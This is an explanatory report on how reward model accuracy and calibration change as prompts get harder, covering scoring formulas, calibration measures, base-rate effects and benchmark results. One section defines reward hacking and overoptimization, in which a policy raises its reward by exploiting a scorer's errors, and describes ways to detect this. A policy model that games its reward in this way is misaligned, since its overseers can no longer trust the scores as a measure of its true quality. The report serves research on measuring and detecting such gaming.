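# Reward model accuracy and calibration as prompt difficulty rises

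## What a reward model's score means, and what makes an input hard

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score, ideally a higher one for a better response. Developers need reward models because a language model in training produces far more responses than people can read. People judge a limited set of responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce their judgements so that it can score responses in their place. In mathematics and programming, an answer key can supply the judgements instead. Training makes the language model that produces the responses, called the policy, more likely to give high-scoring ones. After training, developers can also use the reward model's scores to pick one response out of several.

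Reward models make mistakes, and it is reasonable to expect more of them on hard inputs, just as people find it harder to referee a proof than to mark schoolwork. How bad the problem is depends on what one measures. A reward model may pick the worse of two responses more often as problems get harder, its scores may overstate how many responses are right, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes. Each of these can happen without the others. Published experiments also differ on what counts as a hard input, so this section starts by defining the terms.

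### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at every turn. Each choice gives one training example, consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that returns a single number, as *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes.

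A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to the choices. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and four points to 98%. Elo chess ratings use the same curve, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

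Training adjusts the scorer to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen response. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points below, so training corrects the scorer most for confident mistakes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

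Only the difference $r_A - r_B$ appears in the formula, and both responses answer the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the training data cannot determine this offset. A poem that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to a programming question that scores 3. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with code. The scores may still happen to track quality across prompts, but the loss does not require it. A lower average score on hard prompts is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has detected worse answers there.

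### Scoring answers, steps and written checks

An outcome reward model scores a finished response. When an answer key exists, developers can train the model on labels of right and wrong instead of preferences, and its score then estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Its labels come from people or from simulation, in which a language model completes a half-finished solution many times and the label records how often it reaches the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a given language model will reach a correct answer from that point. A strong model may finish a half-written proof nine times in ten and a weak one twice in ten. Because the PRM receives only the text and not the identity of the model that will continue it, its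 score can't be right for both.

A generative verifier is a language model that writes a check of the response and then gives a verdict. The score can be the probability it assigns to the word "correct", a grade, or the outcome of a vote over several checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an average accuracy on the preference benchmark RewardBench of 87.0% for a single verdict and 89.6% for a majority vote of six. For open-ended work, the verifier often follows a rubric. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model grades a research report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and a weighted average of the grades makes up half of the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a training stage for the verifier because language models of moderate size often struggle to apply a complex rubric.

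Frontier developers in 2026 rely on this generative form. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 grades its own responses against rubrics, and that Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament of paired comparisons. Bradley–Terry models remain the default among scorers that return a single number, and exact answer checkers still supply the reward where a reference answer exists. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the developers they survey reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

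### Calibrated against what?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. A reward model's probability could refer to either of two events, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion in the literature.

A reward model's scores can be tested for calibration as predictions of which of two responses a person will prefer. Among all pairs whose scores differ by about one point, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports this test on held-out comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly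 underconfident, because people chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than predicted. The paper limits its claim about calibration to responses like those in the training data and to the range of scores tested.

The other event is that a response is correct. Calibration in this sense means that about 80% of all answers with a score of 0.8 are right. A raw Bradley–Terry score cannot meet this standard because it is not a probability. The logistic function maps it to a value between 0 and 1, but that value is only the predicted chance of beating an imaginary response with a score of zero, and the position of zero is arbitrary. Agnihotri and Kapoor tried this with a strong open model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on single answers to questions in mathematics, science, code and other fields. The mapped scores predicted a success rate of 0.90, but the true rate was 0.47. This is a very large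 error if the score is read as a probability of being correct, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model was trained, because the training never involved that probability.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who needs a probability must add a separate calibration step. Platt scaling, a common method, uses a set of labelled answers to fit two numbers, one that stretches the scores and one that shifts them. Because the same two numbers apply to every prompt, they can correct a general tendency to score too high, but not an offset that differs from prompt to prompt or overconfidence that appears only on hard prompts.

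A reward model's score can be well calibrated to human preferences without being calibrated to correctness. The Anthropic researchers did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing links that did not work. A reward model that perfectly predicted these workers' preferences would give such responses a high probability of being preferred.

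This section does not use the word in two other senses found in the literature. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call a reward "calibrated" after replacing it with the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. This removes the arbitrary offset, but the result is a rank and does not measure whether a response is correct. If every response is wrong, the highest-scoring one still gets a value near 1. Leng and colleagues report that reward models favour responses that state high confidence, but this is confidence expressed in the policy's wording, not in the reward model's own probabilities.

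### Measures of ranking and measures of confidence

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead pools answers from all prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The pooling matters for Bradley–Terry models. If the correct and wrong answers to one question score 5 and 4, and those to another score 1 and 0, pairwise accuracy is 100% but AUROC is only 0.75, because the correct answer scoring 1 falls below the wrong answer scoring 4.

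Neither measure depends on whether the scores are sensible as probabilities. For that, the usual choice is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score in bin } b - \text{share correct in bin } b\,\bigr|$$

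Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to five answers, of which three are correct, and 0.4 to another five, of which one is correct. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in the upper bin and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the lower bin, so the ECE is 0.2. The scorer is overconfident in both bins. Its average score is 0.6, but only four of the ten answers are correct.

If we replace this scorer with one that returns 0.4 for every answer, all ten predictions fall in one bin. The average score and the share correct are both 0.4, so the ECE is exactly zero. But the new scorer is useless because it cannot tell any answer from any other. Park and colleagues warn of this problem, as do Agnihotri and Kapoor, who report ECE but do not use it to decide comparisons.

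The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is harder for a poor scorer to do well on this measure, because it penalises both inaccurate probabilities and failure to separate good answers from bad. The table compares the two scorers above with a third, which keeps the original ordering but lowers 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2.

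| Scorer | Average score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (0.8 and 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Constant (0.4 for all) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated (0.6 and 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The overconfident scorer and the useless one tie on the Brier score, for different reasons. Recalibration improves the probabilities and leaves the ranking alone.

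A scorer can also have an ECE of zero over a whole test set and still make large errors on the hard part. Suppose it gives 0.6 to ten answers to easy questions, nine of them correct, and 0.6 to ten answers to hard questions, three of them correct. Overall, 12 of the 20 answers are correct, or 60%, so the ECE is zero. On the hard questions alone, the scorer overstates success by 0.3. An overall calibration figure therefore reveals little about the effect of difficulty unless the experimenters also break it down by difficulty.

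*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out another problem with measuring calibration on pairs. If one records the probability the reward model gives to the response that people chose, the outcome is always "yes" by construction, so only a scorer that was certain and always right could reach an ECE of zero. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by taking the probability of the higher-scoring response and checking whether that response was the better one.

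Calibration largely tracks accuracy across reward models, though not entirely. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidate responses per prompt. It used a many-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the four scores into each response's probability of being the best. Models with low expected calibration error (ECE) tended to have high accuracy. The link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints. The paper suggests that a small slip in such tasks ruins the whole response, so confidence tracks correctness less well. It did not test this explanation, and a comparison between models cannot show whether any one of them does worse on its harder mathematics problems.

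### Three meanings of "hard"

Prompt difficulty is how hard the task is to solve. Human graders can rate it, as in the MATH collection of competition problems, which has levels from 1 to 5. Researchers can also measure it by the pass rate, the share of a policy's sampled answers that are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor sampled eight answers from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each of 5,584 MATH training problems. The model got no answers right on 823 problems and at most three right on 1,758, and they used the 1,758 as their hard set. Unlike the human grades, this set depends on the policy, and a stronger policy would yield a different, smaller one.

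Pair difficulty is how hard it is to tell which of two given responses is better. Even an easy prompt, such as a request for a short thank-you note, produces a hard pair when both responses are good. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accuracy dropped as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses in a test pair had to exceed. They name three causes, which the result does not separate: telling good responses apart may take more ability, the training data held few very good responses, and two high scores lie close together. They also left out pairs on which crowdworkers had expressed only the weakest available preference, so the data lacked the closest comparisons.

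Distance from the training data is how much an input differs from the reward model's training examples. Researchers call a distant input out-of-distribution, but such an input is not necessarily difficult. LeVine and colleagues translated English texts and their summaries into French, Spanish and German, and in other trials inserted, deleted or swapped words at random. A French summary is no harder for a French reader to judge than an English one is for an English reader, but it is further from the training data of a reward model trained on English.

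A single example can be hard in one of these three senses and easy in another. One Anthropic test case has an easy prompt, in which a user asks how United States presidential elections work. One response admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation with false figures, putting the number of electors at 270 when there are 538. The honest response is labelled as better, but the reward models strongly favoured the false one. The researchers think this was probably because the misleading response was far from the training data, since people had written it and the reward models had trained only on text from language models. Conversely, an olympiad problem is a very hard prompt, but choosing between a complete proof and a blank page is trivial.

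Experiments often change two of these at once. Park and colleagues test PRMs on MATH problems and on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a selective school competition. They describe the AIME problems as both more challenging and out-of-distribution. If scores are less reliable on the AIME problems, either property could be the cause.

### Selecting and training with the scores

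In best-of-N, the simplest use of a reward model, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so neither an arbitrary offset nor overconfidence that preserves the order changes which response is chosen. Park and colleagues make this point about process reward models (PRMs) and add that calibration becomes important once the score also determines how many responses to draw.

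Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If the average is 0.5, a response that scores 0.9 ends up with +0.4. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting the average cancels any offset shared by all responses to a prompt, so Bradley–Terry scores can be used here. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 32 prompts with eight responses each at every step. Their variant of GRPO omits the original method's division by the spread of the group's rewards, so the size of the differences between rewards still matters.

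On a very hard prompt, all eight responses may be wrong. Grading against an answer key then gives eight zeros, and the policy does not change. A learned reward model will normally give them different scores, so the update moves the policy towards whichever wrong answer scored highest.

### What it means to exploit a reward model's errors

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" for cases in which a policy gains reward through the scorer's mistakes. Some definitions depend on the policy's true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Almost any imperfect scorer seems to meet this definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when optimization leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started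 with. On a set of mathematics problems, that would be a fall in accuracy.

The alternative is to watch the score–truth gap, which is the average reward, read as a probability, minus the true accuracy on the same answers. For example, a policy might start training with an average reward of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.30, and end with 0.65 and 0.40. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.25, so most of the increase in reward does not reflect higher accuracy. But accuracy has still risen by ten percentage points, so no hacking has occurred under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. This result would satisfy someone deciding whether to train, but the reward would badly mislead anyone using it to judge how good the policy is.

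Raw Bradley–Terry scores do not allow this subtraction because they are not probabilities. As a substitute, the Anthropic researchers split their comparisons into two halves, trained a separate reward model on each, optimised a policy against one and scored its responses with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the independent reward model giving the lower one. This method detects errors peculiar to one reward model but, as the researchers acknowledge, would miss errors that both share, so the divergence is more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it.

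A gap on hard problems also doesn't prove exploitation, because it may predate training. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B only on its 1,758 hard problems, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 72.2% to 74.1%. On the training problems, the scorer's average probability of correctness was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The scorer accepted a steady 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. They attribute the overestimate to a calibration fitted on answers of mixed difficulty, and the steady error rate fits that explanation better than it fits a policy learning to fool its scorer.

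## How errors and confidence change when correct answers become rare

A scorer can overstate success on hard problems, as Agnihotri and Kapoor's did, even if its error rates stay the same. When a policy gets most problems wrong, the scorer has many wrong answers it could accept and few correct ones to offset them. Similarly, when a disease is rare, most positive results from a good screening test can be false alarms.

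### What share of accepted answers is correct

Suppose a reward model accepts every answer that scores above some threshold. Let $p$ be the pass rate, TPR the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct, accepted answers then make up $p \times \text{TPR}$ of the total, and wrong, accepted answers make up $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted answers that are correct:

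$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Even if a scorer's TPR stays at 0.9 and its FPR at 0.1, a smaller share of the answers it accepts are correct as the pass rate falls. Out of 1,000 answers with a pass rate of 80%, it accepts 720 of the 800 correct answers and 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so 97% of what it accepts is correct. At a pass rate of 20%, it accepts 180 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and the share drops to 69%. At 2%, it accepts 18 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, and the share drops to 16%.

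The TPR and FPR may change as prompts get harder. If the TPR falls to 0.6 on the hardest set, the scorer accepts 12 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 16% to 11%. This drop is fairly small, given that the scorer now rejects four in ten correct answers. A perfect TPR would only raise the share to 17%, while halving the FPR to 0.05 would raise it to 27%. When correct answers are rare, improving the scorer mostly means getting it to reject more wrong ones.

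The calculation is easier in odds. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become 36 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49.

Real scorers differ a lot in this ratio. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports error rates for a language model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The last three columns of the table apply the formula to each pair of error rates.

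| Scorer | TPR | FPR | Correct among accepted, pass rate 80% | Pass rate 20% | Pass rate 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 97% | 69% | 16% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 91% | 38% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.61 | 0.02 | 99% | 88% | 38% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects almost four in ten correct answers but still leads by a wide margin at low pass rates. Its figures may overstate its performance because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that a false positive rate is informative only when measured on the policy's own mistakes, since a scorer and a policy with similar training tend to share blind spots.

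*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations, reports a case very close to the 2% example. If 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of those flagged by the best independent tool are fabrications. Varying the share of fabrications from 1% to 5% left the tools' ranking essentially unchanged, although the share does affect how useful they are in practice.

A scorer can still be useful on hard prompts. In the example, an accepted answer is almost eight times as likely to be correct as an unfiltered one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the policy's pass rate. This equals the improvement from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. Across 144 pairs of policy and verifier, the gain correlated considerably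 more strongly with the improvement from actual resampling when the limit was ten attempts rather than three. For the scorer in the example, the gain is 17 percentage points at a pass rate of 80%, 49 at 20% and 14 at 2%. It peaks at a pass rate of 25%, so a scorer of fixed quality helps most on moderately hard problems.

Checking each answer several times helps less if the scorer accepts some wrong answers every time. If the checks were independent, two acceptances would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 81 and raise the 16% to 62%. But suppose the scorer always accepts 5% of wrong answers, half of the false positives in the example. Han's formula then caps the share of accepted answers that are correct at 29% for a pass rate of 2%, however many checks one adds and even if the scorer never rejects a correct answer. Han recommends using a different kind of checker, such as a model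 from another family or an external tool.

### Correcting a score for a new share of correct answers

The same reasoning applies to scores read as probabilities. Suppose a scorer is calibrated on a set where half the answers are correct, so 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Because the set is balanced, a correct answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to receive this score. On harder prompts, where only a fifth of the answers are correct, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 4 before seeing its score. A score of 0.8 still multiplies those odds by four, which makes them even, so only 50% of answers with that score are correct.

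Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. If the share of correct answers changes from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, a calibrated score $s$ becomes

$$s' = \frac{s\,\dfrac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}{s\,\dfrac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} + (1-s)\,\dfrac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}}$$

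The table shows what scores calibrated on a balanced set mean on two harder sets.

| Score, calibrated at 50% correct | Meaning at 20% correct | Meaning at 2% correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Even a well-trained scorer can need this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, calibrated on two equally common classes, needs correcting once one of them makes up 80% of the cases. The error reverses on easier prompts. If 80% of the answers in a set were correct, an answer scored 0.8 would have a 94% chance of being correct, so the scorer would be underconfident.

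The correction shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every score, so Platt scaling can make it, but only if it is fitted separately at each difficulty level.

A reward model can still avoid overconfidence on hard prompts, because it reads the prompt as well as the answer. If its training data include many hard problems labelled for correctness, it can learn to give lower scores on such problems. Those scores already account for the low pass rate, so correcting them again would make them too low. Overconfidence arises when the model fails to recognise that a prompt is hard, or when the pass rate falls for a reason not evident from the text.

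The correction also requires the new share of correct answers, which is usually unknown on unlabelled prompts. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways of estimating it. One uses the share of answers that the scorer accepts. If a scorer with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 accepts 11.6% of answers, the estimated pass rate is 2%. When correct answers are rare, a small error in the FPR can change this estimate a lot. If the FPR on these prompts is really 0.12, the scorer accepts 13.6%, and an estimate that still assumes 0.1 is more than 4%, over twice the true rate.

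The other method starts from the old share, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new share and repeats until the estimate settles. Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes. When one class made up 10% of the test set, the repeated correction gave an estimate of 14.7% and the method based on acceptances gave 18.1%. Using the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. Both estimates were too high, falling between the true 10% and the 50% training share. Overestimating the share of correct answers on hard prompts in the same way would leave some overconfidence in place. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that classifiers are often overconfident to begin with and need ordinary calibration first.

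### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the base rate changes in the population, a condition Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For reward models, this means that correct answers get the same spread of scores on hard prompts as on easy ones, and so do wrong answers. Deleting correct answers at random from a test set would satisfy this assumption exactly. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this case prior probability shift and distinguishes it from shifts in which the examples within each class also change. Harder prompts usually cause the second kind of shift, because a correct solution to an olympiad problem looks quite unlike one to a school exercise.

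Measurements of scorers that check reasoning (covered in a later section) suggest that the assumption is often false. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language models recognise correct answers less often on harder problems, but found no clear trend for wrong answers. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), the verifier tended to accept both correct and wrong answers more often on easier tasks. The second pattern would partly protect a scorer on hard problems, because its false positive rate would fall as wrong answers become common.

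The false positive rate can also change because the mix of mistakes changes, even if the scorer treats each kind of mistake as before. Suppose a scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers with an obvious slip and 30% of those with a subtle flaw. If four in five wrong answers are obvious, the overall rate is 10%. If four in five are subtle, it is 25%. At a pass rate of 2% and a TPR of 0.9, that change lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 16% to 7%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* handles this case by dividing each class into subclasses whose shares can change, and warns that correcting for class shares alone may fail. However, harder prompts don't necessarily make mistakes subtler. Zhou and colleagues found that errors made by weak policies are easier to detect than those made by strong ones.

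Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how far a changed mix can distort a measurement. They study tasks in which an answer has to meet two conditions and a separate scorer checks only one of them. In their version of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, an answer had to be correct and to appear in a box. They measured how well the format scorer separated fully successful answers from all failures. Its AUROC is a weighted average:

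$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of failures that have the right format but the wrong answer. $A_{\text{own}}$ is the scorer's AUROC against format failures, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is its AUROC against the other failures, which it has no useful information about.

Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%, and overall success from 30% to 65%. The share of failures that were wrong answers in a correct box, $q$, rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The format scorer's AUROC for separating successes from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, although its AUROC for detecting format failures stayed above 0.99. A perfect format checker's AUROC would have fallen nearly as much, from 0.922 to 0.519.

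Acting on such a figure can do harm. In an engine-design task, the AUROC ranked an imperfect scorer above an exact checker because the imperfect scorer's outputs happened to carry a little information about the other condition. In a third task, on software for heart signals, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the scorer on the improved policy's answers, using labels for overall success, and it became worse at judging its own condition in every comparison. Retraining it with labels for its own condition and mixing in answers from the earlier policy prevented this.

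The mix of wrong answers in these experiments changed because the policy improved, not because the prompts became harder, and the retrained scorers were small. The size of the effect for a large reward model across difficulty levels is unknown. But AUROC is a weighted average over the types of wrong answer whatever causes the mix to change, so a difference in AUROC between an easy and a hard set is ambiguous until someone sorts the wrong answers by type.

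### Why pairwise accuracy can stay the same

When every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, pairwise accuracy is the chance that the correct answer scores higher. If the score distributions for correct and wrong answers stay fixed, that chance is the same whether the policy gets 80% or 2% of its answers right.

A hypothetical scorer gives 0.8 to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. When half the answers are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, and its pairwise accuracy is 80%, counting ties as half. When only a fifth are correct, its pairwise accuracy is still 80%, but its average score is 0.39, almost double the true share of correct answers. The average falls from 0.50 because wrong answers tend to score lower, but it would have to fall to 0.20 for the scorer to stay calibrated.

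The design of many test sets hides this effect. Zhou and colleagues kept four correct and four wrong answers per problem where they could. This is sensible for comparing acceptance rates across difficulty levels, but it removes the scarcity of correct answers that a user would face. Pairwise tests also cover the hardest prompts poorly. At a pass rate of 2%, 85% of prompts yield no correct answer in eight samples and so provide no pair. A benchmark can take the correct answer from a stronger model or a person instead, but the two answers may then differ in style as well as correctness, which can make the pair easier to judge.

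### Telling the causes of overconfidence apart

A reward model can be overconfident on hard prompts because correct answers are rarer, because it is worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or because the policy is weaker than the one its scores are based on. Choosing the highest of many scores also adds an upward bias, but this comes from the selection rather than the prompts.

Suppose the two-valued scorer discriminates less well on hard prompts, giving 0.8 to only 60% of correct answers and to 40% of wrong ones.

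| Test set | Share correct | Average score | Share correct among answers scored 0.8 | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Fewer correct answers | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Fewer correct answers and weaker discrimination | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 60% |

Separating these two causes requires correctness labels for answers to both easy and hard prompts. The experimenter reweights the easy answers so that the share of correct ones matches the hard set, then compares average scores. Here the reweighted easy set averages 0.39 and the hard set 0.46, against a true share of 0.20. Of the total overestimate of 0.26, rarer correct answers account for 0.19 and weaker discrimination for 0.07. Labeling takes the most effort in this test, since at a pass rate of 2%, finding 100 correct answers takes about 5,000 samples.

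Weaker discrimination may not show up in the average score alone. If half the hard answers were correct, the scorer in the last row would still average 0.50 and show no overall gap, but only 60% of the answers it scored 0.8 would be right. The experimenter should also compare the score distributions for correct and wrong answers separately.

A weaker policy can affect an outcome reward model only by producing fewer correct answers or different mistakes. With a process reward model there is also the mismatch described earlier, because a partial solution's chance of success depends on the policy that completes it. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly:

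$$r - q_{\text{new}} = (r - q_{\text{label}}) + (q_{\text{label}} - q_{\text{new}})$$

Here $r$ is the score, $q_{\text{label}}$ is the success rate of the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the success rate of the policy now in use. If a partial solution scores 0.85, and the labelling policy completes it correctly 80% of the time but the new policy 30% of the time, the scorer's own error is 0.05 and the mismatch between the two policies adds 0.50.

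Qiao and colleagues first tested a process reward model for visual mathematics against labels from the original labelling process, so the same policy was behind the training and test labels. The errors centred on zero for a familiar type of problem and were substantially larger for a geometry collection left out of training. The researchers then had a weaker model complete partial solutions 16 times each. Compared with this model's success rates, the scores were too high on average on familiar problems, and more so on an unfamiliar set called MathVision. The mismatch between the weaker model and the stronger policy behind the labels probably explains the result on familiar problems. On MathVision, the reward model's own errors on unfamiliar problems could also have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate the two sources because it does not include the stronger policy's success rate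 there. Having both policies complete the same MathVision solutions would show how much each source contributes.

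## Accuracy on preference benchmarks split by difficulty

A preference benchmark measures pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs, so the result isn't affected by how rare correct answers are on hard prompts. If accuracy falls on a harder subset, either the reward model is worse at telling those responses apart or the labels are less reliable.

Reward models score lower on the subsets that benchmark designers call hard, in some cases by more than 40 points. The largest drops occur in subsets where the wrong responses are more misleading but the problems themselves are no harder.

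### Ordinary prompts with misleading responses

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its Chat section has 358 pairs, many of them from language models of very different strength, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. The Chat Hard section has 456 pairs. Of these, 419 come from LLMBar, a test set for language models that act as judges, and most of them are adversarial. In a typical adversarial pair, the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different prompt. The other 37 come from a chat test called MT-Bench and have close ratings, 7 or 8 out of 10 against 5 or 6, while the MT-Bench pairs in the Chat section include responses rated 10 against responses rated 1. "Hard" in RewardBench therefore refers to what this report calls pair difficulty.

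In 2024, the reward models ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B both scored 96.9% on Chat. On Chat Hard, ArmoRM scored 76.8% and Starling 57.2%, not far above chance. The two models would have appeared equally accurate if tested only on the easy pairs.

Chat Hard mixes several kinds of trick. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) isolates one of them, the pull of an attractive style. When a strong model writes the better response and a weak model writes the worse one, a reward model can pick the better one by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this, *RM-Bench* uses GPT-4o to write both responses in about four-fifths of the pairs. For factual questions, it inserts errors into correct responses. For mathematics and code, it samples GPT-4o repeatedly and keeps one correct and one wrong answer to each problem. In the safety pairs, one response refuses a request and the other complies.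 The pairs not written entirely by GPT-4o are those for harmful requests, where an uncensored Llama model writes the response that complies.

They then prepared each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the better response with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy averages the three comparisons in which the better response has the richer style. Normal accuracy averages the three in which the styles match, and Hard accuracy averages the three in which the worse response has the richer style.

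Liu and colleagues use Schrödinger's cat to illustrate the problem. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

| Model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
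| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest overall average of any model tested, but on Hard comparisons it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on Hard comparisons. In mathematics, Skywork preferred the correct answer in only 28.4% of Hard comparisons.

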